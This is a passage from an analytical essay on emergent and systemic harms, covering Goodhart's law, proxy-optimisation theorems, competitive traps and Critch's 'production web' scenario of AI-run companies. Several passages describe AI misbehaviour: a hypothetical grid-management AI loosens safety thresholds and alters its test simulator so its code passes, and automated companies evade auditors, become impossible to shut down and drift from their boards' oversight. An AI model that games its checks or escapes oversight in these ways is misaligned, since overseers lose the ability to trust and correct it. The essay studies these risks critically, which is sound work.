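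Tight coupling explains the speed of the crash under any of these accounts, since firms that had never dealt with the original seller were trading at absurd prices within minutes. But the episode is weak evidence of hostility to human life, because the market recovered before the end of the afternoon and did not leave people with worse living conditions.

### Sudden cascades and slow accumulation

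The reactor and the flash crash were cascades, in which each change set off the next faster than people could respond. Other harms build up over years. Suppose two hundred farms draw on the same underground water, and each pumps only what its permit allows. If together they take more than the rain replaces, the water level falls a little each year, without anything that looks like an accident, until the shallow wells run dry. Some forecasts about AI also describe damage that accumulates this way, without a single catastrophe.

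A slow process can also lead to a sudden disaster. In 1984 a leak from the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A maintenance worker apparently triggered it by leaving out a metal disk while washing out pipes. But Leveson points out that the company had been cutting costs for years. It had turned off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. A similar leak had occurred the year before. In her view, something else would have set off a disaster if the worker had remembered the disk. She describes this kind of drift in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) as a series of small adaptations that raise the risk although nobody decides to raise it.

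A lack of accidents can encourage the drift. When managers cut spending on safety, usually nothing happens for a while, and they may take this as evidence that the spending was unnecessary. Dulac and colleagues include this false confidence in their explanation of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Cascades and slowly accumulating harms need different remedies. A pause of a few seconds can stop a cascade, as it did in the futures market, because it gives people and machines time to adjust, but it would not help the farmers. Preventing slow harms requires someone to keep measuring the right thing for years and to report the results to someone who can act. That arrangement had broken down in Walkerton, Ontario, before contaminated drinking water made some 2,400 people ill and killed seven in 2000. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested the water, and the private laboratories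 that took over did not have to report contamination to the ministries responsible. The failure was only partly systemic, because the town's water managers had also falsified safety records.

### Whether "emergent" is a word for ignorance

Chalmers's definition of weak emergence gives some support to the suspicion that people call a harm emergent when they simply don't know what caused it. In *Varieties of Emergence* he calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. What people expect depends on what they know. An experienced chemical engineer might have spotted the flaw in the English reactor at once, and after the investigation it would surprise nobody. If emergence were only surprise, a harm would stop being emergent once investigators had explained it.

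Philosophers have looked for a definition of emergence that depends less on the observer. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain argues that a system's emergent large-scale behaviour must be compressible, meaning that a short description can capture it, as well as derivable only by simulation. For example, "a queue two miles long, growing at the back" summarises the positions of many cars, and the queue exists whether or not anybody has noticed it. This seems a good answer to the philosophical objection, but it would be of little use to an accident investigator.

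A more practical test is whether the harm would remain if every part worked exactly as specified. If it would, better parts are not the remedy, however well anyone understands the cause. The English reactor meets this test, and so does Braess's road network. The objection about ignorance clearly fails for the road network, because a driver who has followed all the arithmetic will still need 80 minutes to reach the city. By contrast, an airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left out the sealing rings. With the rings in place, the oil would have stayed in, so the harm came from a faulty part of the work, even though three engines failing together looks like a failure of the whole system.

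A harm can pass the test without being emergent. A landmine that maims someone is working exactly as specified, and asbestos can insulate perfectly while its fibres damage people's lungs. An investigator must also ask whether one part would have done the same harm by itself. Exhaust fumes are harder to classify, because each car does a little damage and the total is mostly a sum. It may be clearer to call such harm accumulated than emergent. The premise about faultless systems covers it in either case.

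The test gives no clear answer when nobody can say what the specification was, as is common with people. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali in Colombia after a pilot tried to select a radio beacon called Rozo. He typed "R", the identifier on his chart, but in the flight computer "R" meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations, from the crew's failure to check the entry to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Only some involve a person or device that did not do its job. She adds that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly, so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule.

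The answer may also depend on what counts as a part. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands during a restart. A liquid used to warm the reactor reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic device then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, which also trapped the gas. Leveson emphasises that the protection devices worked as designed. If only the equipment counts as parts, no part failed and the accident passes the test. But the composition of the catalyst had changed since the original safety tests, nobody had tested it again, and Shell had not properly followed its own procedures for such changes. A technological system includes the firm that runs it, so by the stricter standard a part did fail.

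Taken too far, this reasoning would make every accident a failure, so none could pass the test. Somebody wrote the bad instruction for the English reactor, and one could say that an engineer's specification is to design plants that never release their contents. The test therefore has to use the specifications people had at the time, such as a manual, a permit or a law, and not the ones they later wished they had written. That leaves some room for abuse, since a company and its critics may each choose the document that suits them.

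The test is also difficult to apply to the flash crash. The selling algorithm followed its instruction, but Sarao was breaking the law, and market rules are part of how a market is supposed to work. An investigator would have to know what prices would have done that afternoon without his orders. Anyone can calculate the equivalent answer for the road network, but the answer for the market depends on a model of how thousands of traders would have behaved, and the experts do not agree on one.

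## Why pursuing a narrow goal can damage what it leaves out

In the flash crash, trading volume stopped being a good proxy for how much the market could absorb. This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This rule of thumb doesn't specify how the measure fails, how hard someone has to pursue the target before it does, or whether anybody gets hurt. The premise about narrow goals is a stronger claim, that pursuing a proxy hard damages the things it omits.

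### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The team will probably be better than one chosen at random, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. Extremal failure is harder to foresee, because the proxy works well over the usual range and fails outside it. Wiener's bottle factory failed this way when its customers ran out.

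In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how AI systems learn from scores, gives the example of answer length. Long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure requires someone to game the measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared plague offered a reward for every dead rat, and some residents responded by breeding rats.

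A team that recruits tall but mediocre players mostly wastes its effort. The Hanoi bounty did damage, but only because people could earn it by breeding more of the rats that officials wanted to get rid of. Neither case explains why pursuing a proxy should generally harm what it omits. For that, the two must be connected, and in the best-known formal model they share limited resources.

### A model with a shared limit

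*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a human who wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot, which stands for any powerful optimiser. The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the human values. A function *U* assigns each state its true value to the human. The human cannot write *U* down in full, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*.

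The results depend on these assumptions:

1. More of any attribute is better, other things equal, and value changes smoothly, without jumps.
2. More of any attribute uses up some of a shared limit, which stays fixed.
3. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
4. The proxy rises with every attribute it counts, ignores the others, and never changes.
5. The robot changes the world step by step, stays within the limit, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the limit allows.
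6. Nobody else changes the world, and the outcome of each step is certain.

Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a state in which clean air, which the proxy omits, is still above its floor. The robot could give up a little clean air and use the room this frees under the shared limit to produce more of something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not yet maximized it.

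This can happen without the robot disliking clean air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, because conditions at the floor might be quite comfortable. How bad that state is depends on *U*, which the proof doesn't use.

### Dividing twelve units

Suppose a society divides twelve units of resources among output, clean air and free time, and its proxy counts only output. If clean air and free time must each get at least 0.1 units, the proxy is highest when output gets the remaining 11.8. The table compares the true value of this division with that of an equal split, calculated in two ways.

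| Output, clean air, free time | Sum of square roots | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (equal split) | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 11.8, 0.1, 0.1 (floor of 0.1) | 4.1 | −2.1 |
| 11.98, 0.01, 0.01 (floor of 0.01) | 3.7 | −6.7 |

When value is calculated with square roots, the society loses about a third of the value it could have had by pursuing the proxy. Lowering the floor reduces the value slightly further, but even a floor of zero would leave about 3.5. With logarithms, value falls without limit as the floor approaches zero. A negative value has no special meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

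The two columns differ in how well output can replace the other goods. If people had only 0.1 units each of clean air and free time, they would need about 29 units of output to be as well off as under the equal split with square roots, and 6,400 with logarithms. The logarithmic figure would rise to 640,000 if the floor were 0.01, and at zero no amount of output would be enough. Square roots might suit the loss of some variety in food, while logarithms are closer to the truth for breathable air. A narrow goal is therefore catastrophic only if it omits something essential that nothing else can replace and that can fall very low.

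### Why value can rise before it falls

A society that pursues output may do well for a long time. Suppose it starts with one unit of output and 5.5 units each of clean air and free time, which gives a value of 3.4 on the logarithmic scale. It then raises output by taking resources equally from the other two goods. Value peaks at 4.2, when all three goods reach four units, and then declines. Once output passes about 8.1 units, people are worse off than when they started.

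The reason is that people gain most from whatever they have least of. At the start, a little more output is worth about 1 per unit and costs only 0.18 per unit in lost clean air or free time. With eight units of output and two of each other good, a little more output is worth 0.125 per unit and costs 0.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the relevant quantity the sensitivity of an attribute, meaning how much value changes relative to how much of the shared limit the change uses up:

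sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the amount of the attribute and *C* measures how much of the shared limit is used. Pursuing the proxy helps as long as the attributes it includes are more sensitive than the ones reduced to increase them.

Someone who judged the output target by its first three units would reasonably conclude that it worked. But if the society had started from the equal split, even the first extra unit of output would have made people worse off.

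### When the loss has no useful bound

Theorem 2 shows that, under a certain condition, fully optimising any proxy that omits something can eventually bring true value down to or below any given level, however low. This happens if any one of the omitted attributes has a low enough floor.

The condition is that for every level of value, the states that are at least that good and respect the shared limit form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction would therefore either break the limit or reduce value below that level. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it is also necessary. Without it, the robot could pursue some proxy to the end while true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

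The logarithmic example behaves the same way. It does not strictly fit the theorem, since attributes in the model can be negative and negative numbers have no logarithm.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives an example where the condition fails. One good is always worth twice as much per unit as another, and a unit of either counts equally toward the limit. Optimizing a proxy that counts only the more valuable good then leads to the best possible result.

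Neth also has two objections to the theorem as an account of harm. First, it applies only if floors are low enough, and they may not be. A poor society with one unit of each good has a value of 3 on the square-root scale. Full pursuit of output would make it lopsided but raise its value to 4.1. Second, the condition excludes every value function with a lowest possible value, yet a narrow goal can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad life can get.

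He proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is above its floor today and every possible world with that good at its floor would be worse than today's. Combined with Theorem 1, this condition implies that fully pursuing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The equal split meets the condition even with square roots. If clean air fell to 0.1 and the rest of the resources were split equally between output and free time, value would drop from 6 to about 5.2.

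Actual Balance seems a better foundation for the premise about narrow goals, because it covers ordinary harm and doesn't require infinite losses. But it gives no information about the size of the harm and, like both theorems, concerns only the long run. Neth points out that predicting how soon the damage would come requires further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

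Recent work asks how much depends on the kind of error in the proxy and on the strength of the optimiser. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the shared limit and treat the problem statistically. They write the measured score as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. Harder optimisation means keeping only the cases whose score exceeds a higher bar, as when an employer keeps raising the pass mark on a test for applicants.

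The outcome depends on the tails of *G* and *ξ*, meaning how common their extreme values are. Human height has light tails, so nobody is four metres tall, while wealth has heavy tails, so a few people have thousands of times more than the average.

Suppose that both the goal and the error follow the normal distribution, which has light tails, and that the goal varies more than the error. As the bar *m* rises, the average true value of the cases that pass is roughly

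(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*,

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance. If the goal has three times the variance of the error and the two are independent, about three quarters of a very high score is real. However, among the cases that pass, the correlation between score and goal fades to nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. The employer might notice that test scores no longer predict which of the new staff will do well, and still be right to keep the pass mark high.

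Now suppose that the error has heavy tails, the goal has light ones, and the two are still independent. The highest scores then come mostly from error, so selecting for even higher scores does little for the goal. This is the weak form, in which extra optimisation is useless but does not push the goal to its minimum.

In the strong form, more optimisation pushes the goal towards its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to about a quarter. A single constructed example shows only that this can happen. But this kind of error tends to arise when two aims draw on the same limited resource. A factory that saves money on filters, for example, may have high output partly because it spends less on keeping its air clean.

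In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable AI system will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed proxy goal that rates only outcomes. They define a catastrophe as a result that falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than what a system could achieve if it knew nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. Such an ignorant system is mostly harmless because it lacks the skill to do much damage.

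Their example is an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well if there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

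The formal result is that a safe proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about the designer's values. The minimum is higher when safe outcomes are harder to identify, and when the designer would have to list more of them before reaching one that the system could bring about. Marklund and colleagues think the minimum could be millions or billions of terabytes.

This estimate depends on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human values are more predictable than that, since someone who objects to a famine in one country would probably object to a famine in another. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, though they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation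 to future work.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about the designer's values is enough for some proxy to do better than ignorance, if the system optimises it only weakly. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, but not how to find them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation.

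*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a proxy has to be. "Fragility of value" is the idea that an almost correct description of what people want could still lead to a worthless world if somebody optimised it hard enough. In the paper's example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible arrangements. Its values match human values for three of them, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so a full optimiser will choose that one.

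They prove that when the possible states of the world form a continuous range, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how strict the accuracy test is. They construct one by giving the top score to the worst possible state, in a region so small that the test will almost certainly miss it.

Another of their theorems concerns proxies that count every attribute but weigh them wrongly. In the twelve-unit example, suppose the proxy adds up output, clean air and free time, but treats a unit of output as worth 1.01 units of either of the others. Moving a unit from clean air or free time to output always raises this proxy slightly, so a full optimiser will still drive both to their floors. To protect a good, the proxy has to count it and also reflect that it becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce.

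These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to adopt one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their proxy for the continuous case as not particularly natural. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) also notes that earlier work on Goodhart's law, including the model of a shared limit, does not directly address which models would be informative about extinction.

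### From the theorems to a society

Some of these writers expect their results to apply well beyond machines. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) claims relevance to public policy, education and economics, and Neth mentions GDP as a proxy for welfare. But a society differs from the robot in several ways that matter for the theorems.

A society has no single goal. A factory owner may care only about output, but the workers care about their free time and can refuse overtime or demand more money for it. Prices have a similar effect. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms with no interest in conserving it start to use less. In practice, firms take account of everything they have to pay for. Clean air usually has no price unless a government imposes one, so it is less protected than workers' free time.

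Laws can also raise the floors. If a government guarantees at least two units each of clean air and free time, a society that cares only about output will produce eight units of it. Value on the logarithmic scale will then be about 3.5, compared with −2.1 when the floors were 0.1, so most of the harm is gone even though the goal is just as narrow.

People can also change the goal. Voters replace governments, and regulators ban products, as they did with leaded petrol after a century of use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly changing the proxy can prevent the losses in their model. At each step the human chooses a proxy that counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the human's reactions, each step is an improvement, until the most sensitive attributes matter equally. Neth objects that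 this requires the human to measure every attribute and its importance, when the difficulty of measuring them was the reason for using a proxy. The objection also applies to governments, because they can correct a goal only after somebody has noticed what it is damaging.

Economies also optimise weakly. Firms follow habits, managers settle for results that are good enough, and most people stop working at the end of the day. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that Goodhart's law matters more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they think AI makes it more pressing. A weak optimiser may never pass the peak. If the society that began with one unit of output had stopped at six, its value would have been 4.0, still above the 3.4 it started with.

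Finally, the shared limit can change. A cleaner engine gives people more transport for the same amount of pollution, and a society whose twelve units grow to twenty-four could have more of everything. The theorems assume a fixed limit, so they cannot show that economic growth makes people worse off. But growth alone would not rescue a society that optimised output completely. With twenty-four units and floors of 0.1, it would put 23.8 into output and have a value of −1.4.

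Limits may change, but there are always some. A day has 24 hours, and a river can carry only so much waste before the fish die. Even many different goals may all leave out the same thing. Two hundred farms that draw on the same underground water might grow different crops for different markets, but none would lose money by ignoring the water level until the wells began to fail.

Theorem 1 requires complete optimisation, but a weaker form of its reasoning also applies when optimisation is incomplete. The theorem's proof relies on a small exchange, in which someone gives up a little of what the goal omits to get more of what it includes. People make such exchanges all the time, as when a factory saves money by releasing its waste into a river.

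A society that pursues a narrow goal damages what the goal leaves out only if the omitted good competes with the goal for something scarce and no price, law or organised group protects it effectively. Even then, people become worse off only once further gains are worth less to them than what they lose. An investigator can check the first two conditions fairly directly. The third is harder to check because it requires estimating how much people value what they are losing.

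Neth suggests a rule that requires less information. People pursue the best proxy they have, stop when life seems to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether life is getting better or worse. He considers this a plausible remedy in public policy, but sets aside the legal and institutional reasons that may keep people optimising after the proxy has failed. The farmers might all see that the water level is falling, and any of them could pump less, but that would mostly leave more water for the others to pump.

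## Why competition can keep a harmful process going

A simple example shows the farmers' difficulty in numbers. Ten firms share a river, and each can adopt a new process that earns it £4 million a year. Each firm that adopts it also pollutes the river, causing £10 million of damage a year that falls equally on all ten. An adopter therefore gains £4 million and bears £1 million of the damage it causes, so adopting leaves it £3 million better off, whatever the others do.

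If all ten adopt, each gains 4 and bears 1 from each of the ten processes:

4 − 10 = −6.

When every firm uses the process, each is 6 worse off than if none did. But a firm that gave it up alone would be 9 worse off, because it would lose the extra earnings and still bear the harm from the other firms.

| Firms that adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
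| 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 |
| 9 | −5 | −9 |
| 10 | −6 | – |

The first few firms to adopt the process do well, so their early reports will be favourable. Once five firms have adopted it, even they are worse off than at the start, but the remaining firms still gain by adopting it.

More generally, suppose there are *n* firms, the process earns each adopter *g*, and each adoption does damage *d*. Adopting pays for the single firm if *g* is greater than *d*/*n*, and it harms the group if *d* is greater than *g*. The trap therefore exists whenever

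*g* < *d* < *n* × *g*.

With ten firms and a gain of 4, it applies to any damage between 4 and 40. With a thousand firms, it would apply to damage up to 4,000, because each firm would bear only a thousandth of the harm it caused.

A fine of more than 3 for each adopter would end the trap. A binding agreement would too, like the Montreal Protocol, which governments reached on chemicals that destroy ozone. The agreement doesn't have to include every firm. If five of the ten firms stop together, each loses its gain of 4 but avoids 5 in damage, so all five are better off. The other five do better still because they also keep their gain of 4, so each firm would prefer to be outside the agreement.

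The example makes cooperation look easier than it often is, because the firms themselves suffer all the damage. If the damage fell on people downstream instead, all ten firms would be 4 better off and none would want an agreement. In the example, a firm can also refuse and survive. In a real market, a firm that earns 4 less than its rivals each year has less to invest and may eventually close. Competition then removes the firms that refuse, including those whose owners would have accepted the loss on principle.

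### Ellul, Winner and Hughes on loss of direction

Critics of technology described systems that nobody could redirect long before anyone explained them through competition. *Ellul and Technique*, an introduction to Ellul's ideas, lists the features he saw in technique: its parts are so closely linked that changing one changes the others, and its progress is self-augmenting and has no limits. Self-augmentation means roughly that each advance creates problems and openings that call for further techniques. A town that builds sewers, for example, soon needs treatment works, inspectors and somewhere to put the sludge.

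Winner points out that Ellul still saw people as part of this process. Ellul accepted that technique advances only by satisfying social needs, and that people desire, think and decide at every step. But he complained that they had adapted to technique so thoroughly that their desires and decisions were corrupted too.

Winner's own account starts from the ordinary idea of using a tool, in which a person wants something, chooses a suitable means, uses it, and judges the result against the original aim. Winner thinks this rarely describes life with large technical systems, because hardly anyone has access to the whole sequence. Consumers are involved only at the end, when they accept a system's products, while the people who run it come in at the middle and have to keep their own part working with all the others.

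Under these conditions, people may adjust their goals to suit the means they have, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. They begin to judge their whole lives by the standards of the technical process, such as speed, efficiency and precise measurement. He compares the problem to a car whose driver is still at the wheel but no longer controls it in the way people usually imagine.

Reverse adaptation is difficult to test because someone whose wishes have changed to suit a system may behave like someone who simply likes what it offers. Testing is easier when an organisation has written down its original purpose and an investigator can see whether that purpose changed once the equipment existed.

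The historian Thomas Hughes studied cases like this and called what he found "technological momentum". In his view, a young system is fairly easy to shape, but a mature one has acquired specialised machines, trained staff, investors and organisations that depend on its continuing, so it shapes society more than society shapes it. One of his examples is the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which the US government began building during the First World War to power the manufacture of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it. In 1933 the government gave it a new purpose by making it part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a regional development programme.

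Momentum doesn't require competition, since a state monopoly can have plenty of it. It also doesn't make change impossible. A government acting alone can retrain workers, compensate investors or wait for equipment to wear out. But if rivals are the reason a system continues, acting alone may only shift business to them.

### Selection among rival societies

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows largely its own path and shapes society as it does. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to defend what was sound in the view by proposing a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism.

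Competition between societies resembles natural selection. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and the institutions they build around them, and some combinations produce more wealth or military power. Societies with these more powerful combinations tend to conquer, outgrow or outlast their rivals, and the rivals that survive often do so by copying them. Over time, the powerful combinations spread, even if many of the people involved would have preferred to live differently.

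Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* makes a similar argument within Marxist theory. Marxists have had trouble explaining why a society's institutions should change to suit its technology. Bertram explains it by competition between societies. A more technologically advanced society has a better chance of surviving economic competition and war, so institutions that hold technology back tend to disappear along with the societies that keep them. He presents this as a matter of probability, so an advanced society can still lose and a backward one can survive by luck.

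This is a better explanation than Ellul's, because it identifies what pushes societies in one direction and predicts when the push should weaken. Dafoe emphasises the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one laboratory over five years will see people arguing and choosing, while one who compares continents over five centuries will see mostly the choices that survived, and both may be right. The strength of the rivalry also matters, as does whether the technology gives a real advantage in it. The choice of bicycle design, for example, rarely affects whether a state survives.

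Japan illustrates the importance of rivals. Its armies used many guns in the sixteenth century. After the country united and largely closed itself to foreigners, its rulers restricted gun manufacture, and the technology advanced little for about two hundred years. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns. But the restraint ended quickly after American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and heavy industry.

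This kind of selection favours whatever wins contests, whether or not it is good for people. Public health and schooling probably spread partly because healthy, literate populations make states stronger. A technology that quickly poisoned the soldiers and workers of the country using it would be at a disadvantage. Selection gives much less protection against harm that falls mainly on foreigners, on people who contribute little to a country's power, or on everyone at once. Damage to the climate, for example, weakens a country's rivals as well as the country itself, so it doesn't make any country lose to the others.

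### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) applies this sort of reasoning to artificial intelligence in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls a process robust if it recovers when one participant stops, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter which participant performs which step.

Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep walking and he hurries to catch up. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front may change along the way. Critch adds that if someone wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend alone.

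A process like this usually has a control loop, feedback that returns it to its course. Critch argues that competition can be the control loop for production. In the ten-firm example, suppose a court closes one of the polluting factories. Its customers still want the product, so another firm expands or a new one opens, and pollution returns to roughly its old level. Someone could have predicted this without knowing anything about the individual firms.

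Some of these processes are helpful. Critch thinks many helpful ones keep what social scientists call high-reliability organisations operating, so AI safety could learn from these organisations. He also supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI. He notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects differ between industries. Airlines, for instance, lose passengers when their aircraft crash.

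Critch's short story about war shows how little the individual participants may matter. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and threaten to annihilate the other if it detects one. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another human officers retaliate under public orders to act on whatever the system reports. A false alarm ends in catastrophe in both versions, because each country relies on deterring threats with threats. The story is a poor example of harm without a faulty part, since the detection system malfunctions, but the policy of deterrence explains why one malfunction is enough to kill everyone.

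### The production web

Nothing malfunctions in Critch's main story. Researchers publish an algorithm that lets software manage companies, and managers find that the software can do almost their entire job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster than people can. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

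For a while, life gets better, and goods are abundant and very cheap. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so auditors lose the record of what the companies are doing. Courts cannot easily object because competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down.

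In the last step, the companies no longer need to keep people content. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries must follow or lose influence. A shutdown would now mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a much faster version, automated organisations cover the earth with factories that build more factories. All the versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to the competitive pressure to produce.

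Retelling a story with different characters helps to show which steps competition explains, but it does not show that the ending is likely, since the same writer chose every ending. Competition explains the early steps fairly well, because companies do copy rivals that have lower costs. In a favourable review under Critch's post, the reviewer objects that the stories assume too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against the changes. The reviewer thinks further work on the stories could deal with most of these factors.

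The final step has less support. It resembles the theorem in which a robot reduces everything its goal omits to the lowest possible level, since a machine-run company could build on farmland it has no reason to keep. But farmland has a price, and people who own shares or land can pay to keep it for food. The step therefore requires people to have lost their jobs and also either their property or the power to enforce their rights to it. Writers on gradual disempowerment have since tried to explain how that might happen.

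### The objection about the companies' aims

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their users want, raised a version of this problem in the comments on the post. He asked why a company that truly served its shareholders would maximise production. Such a company could also automate, trade with the others and produce about as cheaply as possible, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want food and breathable air. If food became scarce, it would use its software to secure food as aggressively as other companies used theirs to secure steel. If the whole industry were heading for disaster, an honest automated chief executive would tell the board. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story fail because they have the wrong aims, and that the remedy is to build AI systems with the right ones.

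He also doubted that caring about people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. A company that spends money keeping people alive has less to reinvest, but he thought this would slow its growth only slightly. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of his income while everyone else saved 99% would lose about half his share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, the saver would still be vastly richer than when he started.

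Critch replied that serving the shareholders is a matter of degree. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer of them. The executive warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. On this account, competition causes the companies' aims to go wrong.

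He added that small imperfections can accumulate. If each step preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, almost nothing would remain after a million steps. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the errors are all in the same direction and nobody corrects them.

Christiano was not persuaded, and said that software which keeps a board satisfied while moving further from what its members really want is a central example of software with the wrong aims. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them that they were about to die, he said, those governments would have both the means and the motive to restrain the companies. Critch still put the chance of extinction through this kind of race at 10% or more this century.

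In the ten-firm example, each firm serves its owners faithfully and the owners still lose, so Critch is right that serving shareholders well is not enough. But the example also suggests that deadly harms should be easier to stop than moderate ones. If each process did 30 of damage instead of 10, any two firms would gain by stopping together, because each would give up 4 and avoid 6. This supports Shulman's argument, provided that the firms that stop can survive competition from those that don't.

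Rohin Shah thought the story would stop being plausible if people either coordinated well or built systems with the right aims. This seems right. How much of the danger comes from competition then depends largely on how much a company gains by checking its software less often. Christiano thinks the gain is small, and Critch thinks small gains add up before regulators notice them, but neither had measurements to settle the question.

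### Groups that choose their technologies

Social constructionists object to the whole approach because they hold that social groups decide which technologies prevail, and that a winning design looks inevitable only afterwards. Their best-known case is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle. In the 1870s the leading model had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and a little dangerous, while many women and older men feared breaking their necks on it. Designers tried many models in response to these different demands. The modern arrangement, with two wheels of similar size and a chain, became standard only in the 1890s.

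Nobody could have predicted the winning design from efficiency alone, because the groups disagreed about what a bicycle should do well. This is a strong point against Ellul but a weaker one against Dafoe, because no country's survival depended on which design won. Competition also played a part. Air-filled tyres were first introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them began to win.

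The constructionist method can overlook the people a technology harms, because it studies the groups that helped shape the technology, and those people may not have been among them. In the ten-firm example, a historian could describe in detail how engineers, managers and customers settled on the new process without mentioning the people downstream.

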